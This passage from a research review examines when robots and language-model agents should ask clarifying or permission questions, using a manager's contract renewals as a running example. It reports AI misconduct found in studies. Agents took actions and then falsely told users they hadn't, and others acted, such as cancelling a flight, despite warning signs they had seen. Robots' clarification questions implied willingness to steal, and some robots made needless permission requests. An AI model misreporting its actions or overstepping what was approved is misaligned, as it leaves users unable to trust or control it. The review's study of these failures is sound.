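For the contracts, this is a reason for an agent with doubtful judgement to ask "What matters to you in these renewals?" before drafting them, as well as "Shall I send these?" afterwards. But Roy and colleagues point out that the open question hides the robot's mistakes. If the agent asks "One year or three?" and the manager says "one", she never learns that the agent would have chosen three. She needs to see some of its bad proposals to decide how much autonomy to give it.

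Performative questions could mislead her in the opposite direction. If an agent keeps asking for help it doesn't need, she may think it less capable than it is and may give it less autonomy. Roy and colleagues didn't measure trust or ask participants how often they wanted the robot to consult them. They recommend the approach mainly for dangerous work, where losing track of the robot could be disastrous.

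Roy and Williams (2024) later tried the idea with 404 people in a resource management game. Bezerra, Smith and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies had tested only robots that kept the same level of autonomy throughout an interaction. In practice, an agent would have to notice when its commander's attention was slipping and ask more questions only then.

### What "which one?" implies

A robot's question can also imply something the robot didn't mean. If someone orders a robot to punch a student and it asks, "Do you mean Alice or Bob?", the person will probably conclude that the robot is willing to punch one of them. If the robot then refuses to punch Alice, it still hasn't ruled out punching Bob.

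Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people in a conversation expect each other to be cooperative. Cooperative speakers ask only for relevant information that they need. A robot that will refuse either way doesn't need to know which student is meant, so asking implies that it might obey.

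Robots do this because the program that interprets language typically asks for clarification as soon as it finds an ambiguous word, before any other program has checked whether the robot should carry out the command. In earlier studies, including *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019), people who saw such an exchange were more likely to think the robot would consider the act permissible, and they came to see the act as more permissible themselves.

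The solution that Jackson and Williams propose is to check every possible meaning before asking. The robot makes a temporary copy of its model of the world and simulates carrying out each version of the order. It rules out any version that it can't perform or that involves a forbidden action or result. What it says next depends on how many versions are left:

- If several are left, it asks the person to choose between those and doesn't mention the others.
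- If only one is left, it says that it assumes the person meant that one and starts work.
- If none are left, it explains why it can't carry out any of them.

In a simulated demonstration, the robot could see a plastic vase and a fragile one that it was forbidden to fetch. When a person told it to "get the vase", it said it assumed they meant the plastic one, explained why it couldn't get the fragile one, and went to fetch the plastic vase. The method is practical only for orders with a handful of possible meanings, and an order like "Take the thing to the place" might have thousands.

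Jackson and Williams showed online participants one of two videos and analysed the answers of 80 of them. In both videos, a man alone in an office with a robot says he deserves a bonus and tells the robot to steal the cash box. In one, the robot asks whether he means the green cash box or the red one. In the other, it says it can't steal either one because stealing is forbidden. Participants then rated the robot and the order.

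| Compared with participants who saw the robot ask, those who saw it refuse… | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| thought it more intelligent | 798 |
| thought its response more appropriate | 7,691 |
| were less likely to think it saw the theft as permissible | 12,924 |
| were less likely to see the theft as permissible themselves | 18.7 |

The evidence is weakest for the most worrying effect, on people's own moral judgement, though a Bayes factor of 18.7 is still fairly strong. The experiment compared a question with a refusal and had no version in which the robot stayed silent, so the question may have made theft seem more acceptable, or the refusal may have reminded people that it is wrong. Jackson and Williams allow for both explanations. Participants also only watched the exchange, because the researchers thought it unethical to make them give an immoral order.

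The order to steal was ambiguous only about the task, but a question about the task can also take a level of autonomy for granted. If the agent asks the manager, "Shall I send the renewals today or tomorrow?", it implies that it will send them without her reading them first. She may answer "tomorrow" while thinking only about the date. The agent shouldn't treat that answer as permission to send them unread, since it never asked for that permission. It could instead ask, "Do you want to read these before they go out, and if not, which day should I send them?" Jackson and Williams didn't test questions like these, but Grice's reasoning applies to them just as well.

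Their rule for when only one meaning remains is also risky if it's unclear how much autonomy the agent has. Suppose the company forbids the agent to cancel contracts, and "sort out" could mean either cancel or renew. Under the rule, the agent would say it assumes she meant renew, and start renewing. The ban rules out cancelling, but it doesn't show whether she wants the agent to do the rest alone. Jackson and Williams decided against having the robot wait for confirmation because of the delay and the extra burden on the person. They accept that waiting may be better when a wrong assumption would have serious consequences.

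### An answer or a new command?

Lakhnati, Pascher and Gerken (2023), in *Exploring a GPT-based Large Language Model for Variable Autonomy*, found that some people who hear a question don't answer it. Twelve participants used virtual-reality headsets to work with three simulated robots, each running on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. One robot was strong, one could fly, and one was small and drove on wheels. Participants could say anything they liked to the robots. For each of seven tasks, a picture showed the intended final scene, such as three plates in the bin. The session took about 27 minutes, followed by a questionnaire and an interview.

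When two participants told a robot to put a vase next to a bed, it replied that it could only place the vase on certain surfaces, such as the bed or the ground, and asked which to use. One said, "on the ground". The other said, "Jupiter, please place the vase on the ground", a complete command that would have made sense without the question. Participants fell into two such groups, those who answered the robots' questions and those who picked out the useful details and gave a new command.

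In interviews, the second group mostly attributed this to a lack of trust. One participant could tell that the robot was inviting a reply but didn't believe it would understand one, partly because it took so long to respond that its memory might have been "wiped". Even the participant who answered "on the ground" had initially planned to say the robot's name and the full command every time, in part to keep the wrong robot from responding.

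An agent therefore needs to recognise that a new command may be an answer to its question. It also shouldn't infer too much from how the reply is phrased. If the agent asks "One year or three?" and a manager replies "Draft all eleven for one year", she may sound as if she wants closer control, but she may just doubt that the agent remembers what it asked.

The robots sometimes annoyed people by asking for permission that participants thought they had already given. One robot that was told to pick up a key first asked whether it could go over to it. Three participants said this kind of question surprised them, and one pointed out that a person would simply walk over and get the key. Yet when another participant told a robot to throw away three plates, it fetched and binned them one after another without asking. The robots had no consistent rule for which steps needed approval, so people couldn't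 learn what to expect. Lakhnati and colleagues suspect that the way they connected the language model to the robots' actions may have caused some of the needless requests.

The commander learned something useful from other questions. One participant, who had noticed only one key, asked for "the key" and learned from the robot's question that there was a yellow key and a red key. The robot needed the answer, but its question also improved the commander's awareness, as the unnecessary questions did in the space-station experiment.

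Participants could have set a robot's autonomy themselves by telling it to do one thing at a time and ask for permission. The system would have retained that instruction for the rest of the conversation. People generally seemed not to expect that they could talk to a robot about how to work together. Most also decided at the start how complicated to make their commands, and didn't change that even after the robots made mistakes. Lakhnati and colleagues therefore propose a calibration phase, in which the person and the language model first agree on how to communicate. The same conversation could cover which steps the agent may take alone, but they haven't tested it.

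The study had twelve participants, nearly all students or employees of one university, so it can show that people reply in both ways, but not how common each is. GPT-4 was also slower and clumsier in conversation than more recent models, so people may now be more willing to answer an agent's questions.

A larger limitation is that the tasks were simulated. In all the experiments with participants described here, the researchers chose the goal, and mistakes had no consequences after the session. A student who forgives a robot for ignoring an order about simulated rocks might not forgive an agent that signs a contract in her name. None of the researchers asked participants beforehand how much autonomy they wanted the robot to take and then checked whether the robot had estimated this correctly.

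Short sessions also can't show how preferences change as people get used to an agent. One of the twelve participants at first found the robots' explanations of what they could and couldn't do useful, but was tired of them by the end of a session: "I know by now what you can do". *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of research on how robots affect people's sense of control, calls for longer studies in real settings.

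## Language-model agents: noticing a gap and choosing a question

In most of the robot experiments, the researchers decided in advance what the robot would ask. A language-model agent usually has to notice for itself that an instruction leaves something out, then choose a question that would supply it. Researchers have built and tested methods for both steps, though mostly for missing information about the task.

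### Separating two kinds of doubt

An agent can be unsure of its next step for two reasons. If the manager wants the cheapest of 200 suppliers, the request is clear but the work is hard, so the agent should work carefully. If she says "renew the usual ones", the work is easy but the agent doesn't know which contracts she means, so it should ask. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish between these cases. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent give two scores at every step. Action confidence is how likely its next action is to bring the task closer to completion. Request uncertainty is how incomplete the instruction is, on this scale:

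- 0 means that the request settles every detail and only one solution is correct.
- 0.5 means that it leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has a preference, so the agent would be guessing.
- 1 means that critical details are missing and many interpretations are equally valid.

The prompt also instructs the agent to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option. Before choosing an action, the agent writes down a score for its request uncertainty and explains it. If the score is 0.5 or higher, the action must be a request for clarification. The scores and explanations stay in the agent's history, so it can consider them later. This method requires only a prompt, so it works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

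Matsnev tested the method with five language models on simulated online shopping and household chores. Half of the tasks lacked a detail, such as the colour of a product or where to put a mug. If the agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the full instruction. Matsnev compared the method with two others that use a single confidence score. One discards the score after each step, and the other keeps it in the history.

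The table shows averages across the five models. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the agent's questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests it asked about.

| | One score, dropped | One score, kept | Two scores, kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, shopping | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| F1, chores | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Right decision on whether to ask, shopping | 32% | 29% | 49% |
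| Right decision on whether to ask, chores | 58% | 63% | 68% |
| Tasks completed, shopping | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Tasks completed, chores | 41% | 41% | 37% |

Agents with two scores were clearly better at deciding when to ask than agents with one, but their F1 was no higher than that of an agent that always asks. Because half the requests were incomplete, always asking would have given an F1 of 0.67. The two-score agents matched that on chores but fell well short of it on shopping, where their decisions were no better than a coin toss. One of the models, GPT-5.1, asked for clarification on only 10.5% of the incomplete shopping requests. On chores, it asked for clarification on 48% of the incomplete requests, and 94% of its questions were needed.

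Better questions didn't lead to more completed tasks, even though the agent received the full instruction whenever it asked about an incomplete one. In the runs where only the two-score agent failed, Matsnev found that it often reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and then thought little about what to do. Across all the tests, including three without deliberate gaps, the completion rate was 28.6% with the simplest method and 27.0% with two scores.

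The scale also concerns the details of the task, so an agent might give "Renew all eleven contracts on last year's terms" a score of 0 and send the letters, even though the instruction leaves unclear how much autonomy the agent has. A designer could add a third score for doubt about permission, but this might divert still more of the agent's reasoning from the work. A single threshold for every action also ignores how much harm a mistake would do. Sending a letter should require much more certainty than reading a contract.

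### Rewarding a question for what its answer adds

Training is an alternative to prompting. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate language model, called a clarifier, to ask questions on an agent's behalf. After each tool use, the clarifier reads the conversation and the tool's output, then either asks the user a question or stays silent.

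During training, the researchers have a written description of what the user really wants, which the agent can't see. They measure how probable the clarifier's own model makes that description, first without the question and answer and then with them. The reward is the difference, averaged over the *L* tokens (words or parts of words) in the description:

reward = [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)] ÷ *L*

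Suppose the model gives each token of the manager's true goal a probability of 0.20 before the question. If her answer raises this to 0.25, the reward is log(0.25 ÷ 0.20), or 0.22. If the clarifier asks about something she has already explained, the extra text may distract the model. If the probability falls to 0.18 as a result, the reward is −0.11. Staying silent always gives a reward of 0, so the clarifier learns to ask only when the answer is likely to help.

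This reward differs from a drop in entropy, which measures only how much less uncertain the agent has become. An answer that made the agent certain of the wrong goal would reduce entropy but earn a negative reward.

At each point in training, the clarifier tries several questions, and another language model plays the user and answers them. Training then makes the questions that earn above-average rewards more likely. If the simulated user revealed everything in response to "Can you tell me more?", the clarifier would learn to ask that every time. Deng and colleagues therefore used a simulated user that gives details only when the question is specific and relevant.

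The clarifier was trained on 500 records of simulated retail tasks and tested on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with five different agents. On average, it raised the share of tasks completed from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained clarifier almost five times as large asked 2.6 questions per task, and the agents completed 23.0% of tasks.

With one of the agents, the researchers also tried other rewards:

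| Clarifier | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Rewarded when a language model judged the question good | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Rewarded for the goal's probability after the answer | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Rewarded for the increase in that probability | 17.8% | 1.3 |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that the comparison with the earlier estimate matters, because without it the clarifier gets credit for information that was already clear from the conversation.

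The gains are small, however. On retail tasks, three of the five agents improved by only 0.9 percentage points, which is one task in 115. The agent in the table completed only 18.0% of tasks even when it had the user's full goal from the start, so asking about the goal could not have prevented most of its failures.

The reward also has a weakness for questions about autonomy, because it weights every token of the goal equally. Suppose the manager's goal is 50 tokens long, and she uses five of them to say that she wants to see the letters before they go out. An answer that doubles the probability of each of those five tokens gets a reward of 5 × log 2 ÷ 50, or 0.07. An answer that doubles the probability of each of 30 tokens about suppliers and prices gets 0.42. The clarifier would learn to ask about suppliers and prices, although sending a letter without approval could do much more harm.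 The clarifier also can't ask anything until the agent has used a tool, so if the agent starts by sending the renewals, the question comes too late.

The reward also doesn't subtract anything for interrupting the user, so any question that helps even slightly scores higher than silence. Deng and colleagues say that in practice an agent or a separate controller should check whether the expected benefit outweighs the burden on the user. That comparison requires both to be on the same scale. A gain in log probability doesn't indicate how many minutes of the manager's time an answer is worth, which is why the decision models use utilities.

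### Keeping several possible goals in view

The clarifier's estimate of what the user wants exists only as probabilities inside a model, so the user can't inspect or correct it. GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue) keeps its estimates as a list of goals in plain language. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, base it on the assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine pursue the same goal but only the person knows what it is. In the usual version, the designer lists every possible goal in advance and the person's goal never changes. But a shopper may start by asking for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12, and mention only when asked that it can't contain dairy. GOOD therefore lets the list change during the conversation:

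1. A language model reads the latest exchange and proposes new sets of goals, including some that the user has only implied.
2. It compares pairs of these sets and judges which of the two is more likely, given the conversation.
3. GOOD turns the results into a score for each set and removes sets that lose too often.
4. The part of the agent that acts receives the high-scoring sets, along with a list of the doubtful ones. It then takes an action or asks the user about something.

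A set gets two win points for each comparison it wins and two loss points for each one it loses. If the model considers two sets equally likely, both get one win point, and if it considers both unlikely, both get one loss point. The score is:

score = (win points + 1) ÷ (win points + loss points + 2)

The agent treats a set as settled if its score is at least 0.85 and the variance, a measure of how uncertain the score is, is at most 0.02. Three wins and no losses are enough, since they give a score of 7/8. With one loss, a set needs eight wins.

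In GOOD, the language model chooses a topic given the likely and doubtful goals, without calculating which question would be most valuable. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) describes a similar design, in which a language model also words each question, based on the task, the conversation so far and the progress made.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and two kinds of programming task. Language models played the users, following written profiles, and graded the results. The comparison agents had either the whole conversation or a summary of it, but no list of goals. In every kind of task, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat the comparison agents, at a slightly higher cost per round. But the researchers tried seven configurations of GOOD and only one of each comparison agent, which makes it easier for the best GOOD configuration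 to score higher.

A smaller test shows more clearly where the method succeeds and fails. It used 30 multiple-choice questions, with the possible answers standing in for a user's possible goals. When the 20 candidates included the correct answer, GOOD's pairwise comparisons always identified it. On the same candidates, asking a model directly for the best one or for a probability for each worked only 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods.

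The weak point is therefore proposing the right hypothesis. If "wants to approve the letters first" isn't on the list, comparing the listed hypotheses won't reveal that the manager wants this. Milli and colleagues' robot had a similar problem when its model lacked a feature that the person cared about.

### Pairs of tasks that test restraint

An agent can score well on noticing gaps by always asking. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by testing agents on pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one task, but in the other a single change, such as a missing name or a broken tool, gives it a reason not to. To pass the second task, the agent must explicitly refuse or ask for clarification without having already taken the action in question. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair completely right, and one that chooses at random gets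 at most a quarter of the pairs right.

The benchmark has 263 pairs in 42 simulated settings. Across 17 language models, agents passed 80.6% of the tasks in which they should act and 59.1% of those in which they shouldn't. They got both tasks right in 45.7% of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on this measure, at 59.5%, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Opus was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. These models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

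Here are five of the eight kinds of reason not to act, with the average share of pairs in which agents got both tasks right:

| Reason not to act | Example | Both tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable tool | The user wants a file converted, but the tools can't write the new format | 67% |
| Missing detail | The user wants a patient's record sent but doesn't say which patient | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | 39% |
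| High stakes | The user wants their salary details posted to a company-wide channel | 36% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says a meeting is at 2 pm, but the calendar has it at 3 pm | 28% |

The salary example comes closest to a question about autonomy. The task is clear, but the agent is supposed to confirm that the user has thought about the consequences before it goes ahead. Agents were bad at this, and in general they took little account of the stakes. When they should have held back, they refused or asked in 63% of replies on tasks that involved changing something and in 62% on tasks that only involved reporting information. An agent that weighed the consequences as in the contracts example would hold back more often when a mistake was harder to undo.

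Agents also failed after they had the information they needed. In 74% of failures where the problem became apparent only during the work, the agent had seen the warning sign and carried on. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the user's instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they took the action and then told the user they hadn't.

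Being good at the work didn't help, since an agent that passed the first task of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to pass the second.

Liu and colleagues count a refusal and a question as equally good, and the run ends without an answer from the user. Their results therefore show whether an agent notices a reason to stop, but not whether it would ask a useful question or act properly on the reply. They also decided when an agent should stop, based on what would be reasonable without further instructions. Users would differ in whether they were grateful for a check before their salary went public or resented it, and the study leaves such preferences to future work.

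### Asking about autonomy itself

None of these tests measures whether an agent can find out how much autonomy its commander wants. The closest case is a simulated software developer in Ma and colleagues' tests, who is comfortable with questions throughout the work but wants them kept short and usually answers only the first. This preference is about interruptions and doesn't determine which steps he wants to approve. Ma and colleagues also report no separate score for whether GOOD learned it.

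The first version of Friday, the office assistant from 2000, asked its users whether it should make similar decisions on its own in future, but it sometimes applied their answers too widely. A language model could record such an answer in words, including the conditions the user attached.

GOOD could be adapted for this purpose. The following example is only an illustration, and Ma and colleagues haven't tested anything like it. Suppose the manager has told the agent to sort out the contracts, and the language model proposes four sets of goals:

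- Renew for one year and send the letters without showing her.
- Renew for one year, but she wants to approve the letters first.
- Renew for three years and send the letters without showing her.
- Renew for three years, but she wants to approve the letters first.

Last year's contracts ran for one year, so the model rates both one-year sets more likely than either three-year set. It has no evidence about whether she wants to approve the letters, so it rates those two equally likely. Each has two wins and a tie, which gives it five win points and a score of 6/7, or 0.857. The variance is 0.015, so both pass GOOD's thresholds. The agent's confidence about contract length has raised both scores, so it would treat as settled both that she wants to approve the letters and that she doesn't.

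A designer could prevent this by keeping a separate list of hypotheses about autonomy. "Send without showing her" and "wants to approve first" would then compete only with each other. They would tie at 2/3 each, and the tie would prompt the agent to ask. Requiring such a list for every task would also avoid GOOD's weak point, since the list would include the approval hypothesis from the start.

Suppose the agent asks, "Do you want to read the letters before they go out?" and she replies, "Only the ones where the price went up." Her answer fits neither hypothesis, so GOOD can add a new one, that she wants the agent to send the renewals that cost no more than last year and show her the rest. She can read the new hypothesis and correct it if it is wrong.

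The scores reflect how often a language model ranked one hypothesis above another, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean there is an 85% chance that she wants the letters sent. Before relying on the scores, the agent would still have to convert them into realistic probabilities, update those after each reply as in the contracts example, and apply a threshold that depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

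To reuse her answer, the agent would also have to store it separately from the task. GOOD removes goals once the agent has achieved them, so her wish to see price increases could disappear along with the finished renewals. The agent should also record what the question was about, because permission to send renewals is weak evidence about what else she would allow. If she later tells the agent to order office chairs, it could ask, "With the renewals, you wanted to see only the price increases. What would you like to see before I order these?"

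## Language-model agents: when to ask and how often

An agent with a useful question must also decide when to ask it and whether it is worth one of the few interruptions the commander will tolerate. Researchers have studied both decisions mainly by removing details from tasks that agents could otherwise do.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made 285 such tasks from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro has agents repair real code. A language model removed one or two details from each instruction. They were of four kinds:

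- Goal: what to produce, such as a file in a particular format.
- Constraint: a rule or limit, such as a range of dates.
- Input: which file or database to use.
- Context: background knowledge, such as what the company means by a "qualified lead".

Agents could question a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing details and told them to use their own judgement about anything else. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 completed all 100 tasks with full instructions, 47 with details missing, and 78 with details missing but questions allowed. A task counted as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded (pass@3). This measure is generous, since a manager usually gets one attempt, and an agent that succeeds in only 40% of independent attempts would score 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

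Vague wording did more harm than a missing detail. On about 230 altered versions of the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash had a pass@3 of 30% when a detail was missing and 19% when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced it. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap, whereas a vague phrase often leads them to a confident wrong guess. An instruction to "sort out" something is vague in the same way.

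In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues report a steeper drop. Agents passed 75–89% of tasks with complete information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing. The researchers then trained a fairly small model, rewarding it for asking about real gaps and for not asking needlessly, and it asked better questions and completed more tasks. They also argue that an agent that succeeds without asking "got lucky". That is too strong for the *LHAW* tasks, because some of them left out details that were easy to infer. On the MCP-Atlas tasks of this kind, every model scored at least 90% without asking.

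### Telling the agent how busy the user is

One of Pu and colleagues' tests is close to a test of autonomy. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user and counted the questions it asked over 300 runs with each description. The last column shows how much being able to ask questions improved its average progress through a task.

| Description of the user | Questions | Improvement from asking |
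|---|---|---|
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer; the agent should not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Working on other things, but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Very busy; the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

When the user was busy, the agent asked fewer than half as many questions as when the user was waiting, but still got about two-thirds of the benefit. It averaged about one question per run when the user was waiting and the missing detail was essential, and about one question every five runs when the user was busy and the detail was easy to infer.

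So an agent can adjust to a preference the commander states. The busy user's description also told the agent to "make a reasonable assumption" about minor details, which gives it some autonomy. But the agent didn't have to estimate how much autonomy the user wanted, and its questions were about the task. If the manager writes only "I'm in meetings until Thursday", the agent can infer that the manager would rather not be interrupted, but not whether it may send the renewals.

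### When an answer comes too late

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested how quickly an answer loses its value. They ran 84 of the *LHAW* tasks with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and added DeepSeek V3.2 for MCP-Atlas only. First they measured how many actions each model needed for a task when it had the full instruction. Then they restarted the task with a detail missing and either never supplied it or supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of that number of actions, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment measured only the effect of the answer's timing. There were three attempts at each task under each condition, more than 6,000 runs in total.

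The researchers expected an answer to lose value as the agent commits itself to a guess. They define commitment, C(*t*), as the share of the agent's actions up to time *t* that depend on the missing detail, and they propose an upper limit on what the answer is worth:

value at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(*t*))

Suppose the manager's agent spends eight actions reading the contracts and then six writing renewals on the assumption that she wants one-year terms. If knowing the right length was worth 7 points at the start, it is now worth at most 7 × (1 − 6/14), or 4 points.

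The formula assumes that the agent can't undo what it has done, which is true of a sent letter but not of a draft. It also gives strange results early on. If the first action depends on the missing detail, C is already 1, so the answer should be worthless according to the formula, even though the agent has wasted only one action. Measuring commitment as a share of the whole task would avoid this. The idea behind the formula is still reasonable. A misunderstood goal affects nearly everything an agent does, so information about the goal should lose value quickly. A missing input matters only in the steps that use the data, and the agent may find the right file by looking around.

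The table shows the average pass@3 on two of the benchmarks. The number of results in brackets counts each combination of task and model.

| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal (18) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input (28) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
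| MCP-Atlas, constraint (23) | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal (21) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input (24) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint (31) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as one that had known it from the start. Most of the benefit was gone by 30%, and all of it by 70%. These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second action. Information about inputs helped less than information about the goal, but it still helped a little until halfway.

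### What the timing results support

The paper's abstract goes further, claiming that supplying any type of information after the halfway point "degrades performance below never asking at all". The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this, since goals, inputs and constraints all helped even when supplied at 90%. Constraints, for example, raised the score from 0.56 to 0.68. On MCP-Atlas, late information about goals and constraints made practically no difference. The largest shortfall in the table is for inputs supplied at 90%, 0.25 against 0.33, a difference of about two results out of 28.

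The late benefits on SWE-Bench Pro also need caution. With the full instruction, a model finished some of these tasks in a single action, so the message meant for the 90% point arrived after the first action. That would make late information look more useful than it is. The perfect score for inputs supplied at 10%, higher than with the full instruction, could be chance. Gulati and colleagues also suggest that agents may take more notice of a detail when it arrives in a separate message than when it is inside a long instruction.

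The office tasks add little evidence. Agents passed at most 29% of them even with full instructions, and information about the goal didn't help at any point. For missing context, there were only 5 results on MCP-Atlas and 12 on SWE-Bench Pro, too few to show a pattern. The researchers found a statistically significant benefit only on tasks that agents consistently failed without the missing detail, and then only for goals and constraints, up to 30%.

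Even when the agent succeeds, a late answer can waste work. On the office tasks, the agent would have skipped about 22% of the actions it took before a message at 90% if it had had the full instruction, and none of those it took before a message at 10%. The 22% figure overstates the waste, because an agent that searches for the right table also learns how the database works.

For the contracts, the agent should ask early what the manager wants the renewals to achieve. It can probably ask later whether it may send the letters itself, because it reads and drafts in much the same way whether or not she wants to see them. Her answer is nearly as useful just before the first letter goes out as it is at the start, but much less useful once that letter has gone. The agent could therefore wait until it has drafts to show her, but not until the last minute, because she may take hours to reply. Gulati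 and colleagues supplied only information about the task, so their experiment doesn't test when to ask for permission.

### When agents choose for themselves

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask a simulated user questions at any time. The prompt for every agent included a warning that the task might lack critical information and an instruction to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

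These rates depend on more than the model. On tasks from the same benchmark, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. On code repair, Sonnet's rate was only 11%. The two studies used different prompts and selected tasks differently. A commander therefore can't assume that an agent that asked often on one job will do so on the next.

GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session on average, and Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked at the best time. But all of these sessions used the office tasks, where they had found no benefit from learning the goal at any point, so it isn't clear that asking sooner would have helped. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%. The researchers suggest that the quality of a question may matter more than how often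 an agent asks. Yet they describe GPT-5.2's questions as more specific, so something else about the models may explain Sonnet 4.5's higher success rate.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in these experiments, so the percentages describe agents of late 2025.

### Putting a price on a question

More recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, appear in an experiment on how often agents should ask. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, gave agents an interruption budget, which is a cap on the number of messages in which an agent may ask the user for something. They also priced each question, because a count treats a useful question and a pointless one alike. Their user-attention cost for a conversation is:

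cost = Σ [1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)]

The sum is over the agent's questions. Each question adds a penalty of 1, plus up to 1 for the effort of reading it and up to 1 for being avoidable. Readability, *r*, runs from 0 to 20, and value, *v*, from 0 to 10. A language model assigns both scores. It gives a question a high value only if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it, and the user can supply it.

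Suppose the agent asks the manager, "Do you want to read the letters before they go out?" With a readability of 18 and a value of 9, the question has a cost of 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 units. A dense paragraph asking her to confirm prices already on file, with a readability of 10 and a value of 2, has a cost of 1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 units.

Two people compared pairs of conversations without seeing these scores. When both conversations contained the same number of questions, they found the one with the higher cost score more tiring in 75% of the cases where they had a preference. Nearly all of this agreement came from the value score. Reading effort alone matched their judgments only 57% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance, though the paired conversations differed little in reading effort. When the number of questions differed, they found the conversation with more questions more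 tiring overall only 62.5% of the time. A few pointless questions may therefore annoy a commander more than a larger number of sensible ones.

### One to three questions

The main experiment covered 382 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel, telecoms and online shopping. A language model played the customer, who began with a general request and gave details only when the agent asked. The table shows results averaged across eight models. Reward is a score out of 100 for how well the agent did the task.

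| Questions allowed | Reward | Cut in attention cost | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 100% | 72% | 0% |
| One | 42.3 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 45.4 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 46.6 | 36% | 94% | 80% |
| No cap | 49.4 | – | 100% | 100% |

The last column is a fairer measure of what agents lose under a cap, because the 86–94% of total reward that they kept includes the 35.4 points they earned without asking anything. With a cap of one question, they lost half of what asking had added.

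Whether removing the three-question cap is worthwhile depends on the user. Zhang and colleagues multiply the attention used by a weight λ and subtract the result from the reward. λ is how much reward the user would give up to save one unit of attention. Removing the cap raised the reward by 2.8 points and used 1.6 more units of attention, or 1.8 points per unit. Users whose λ is higher than that are better off with the cap, while others may prefer to answer the extra questions.

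The best limit also depends on the task. Agents limited to one question kept 93% of the gain from asking on shopping tasks, but only 20–35% in the other three domains. The limit counted messages, and a shopper can give a size, a colour and a maximum price in reply to one message. Agents with only one question put more than one request in 64% of their messages. On shopping tasks, a stated allowance of three questions even increased the demand on the shopper's attention by 10%, perhaps because agents treated it as an invitation to ask.

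Softer measures were less effective. Telling the agents to ask sparingly cut the cost by 16%, while a value-of-information gate, adapted from a method by Yijiang River Dong and colleagues, raised it by 4%. With the gate, the agent listed up to five things the user might want, gave each a probability and imagined the replies to several questions. It asked the best question only if the reply would, on average, raise the probability of the leading interpretation by more than about 0.27.

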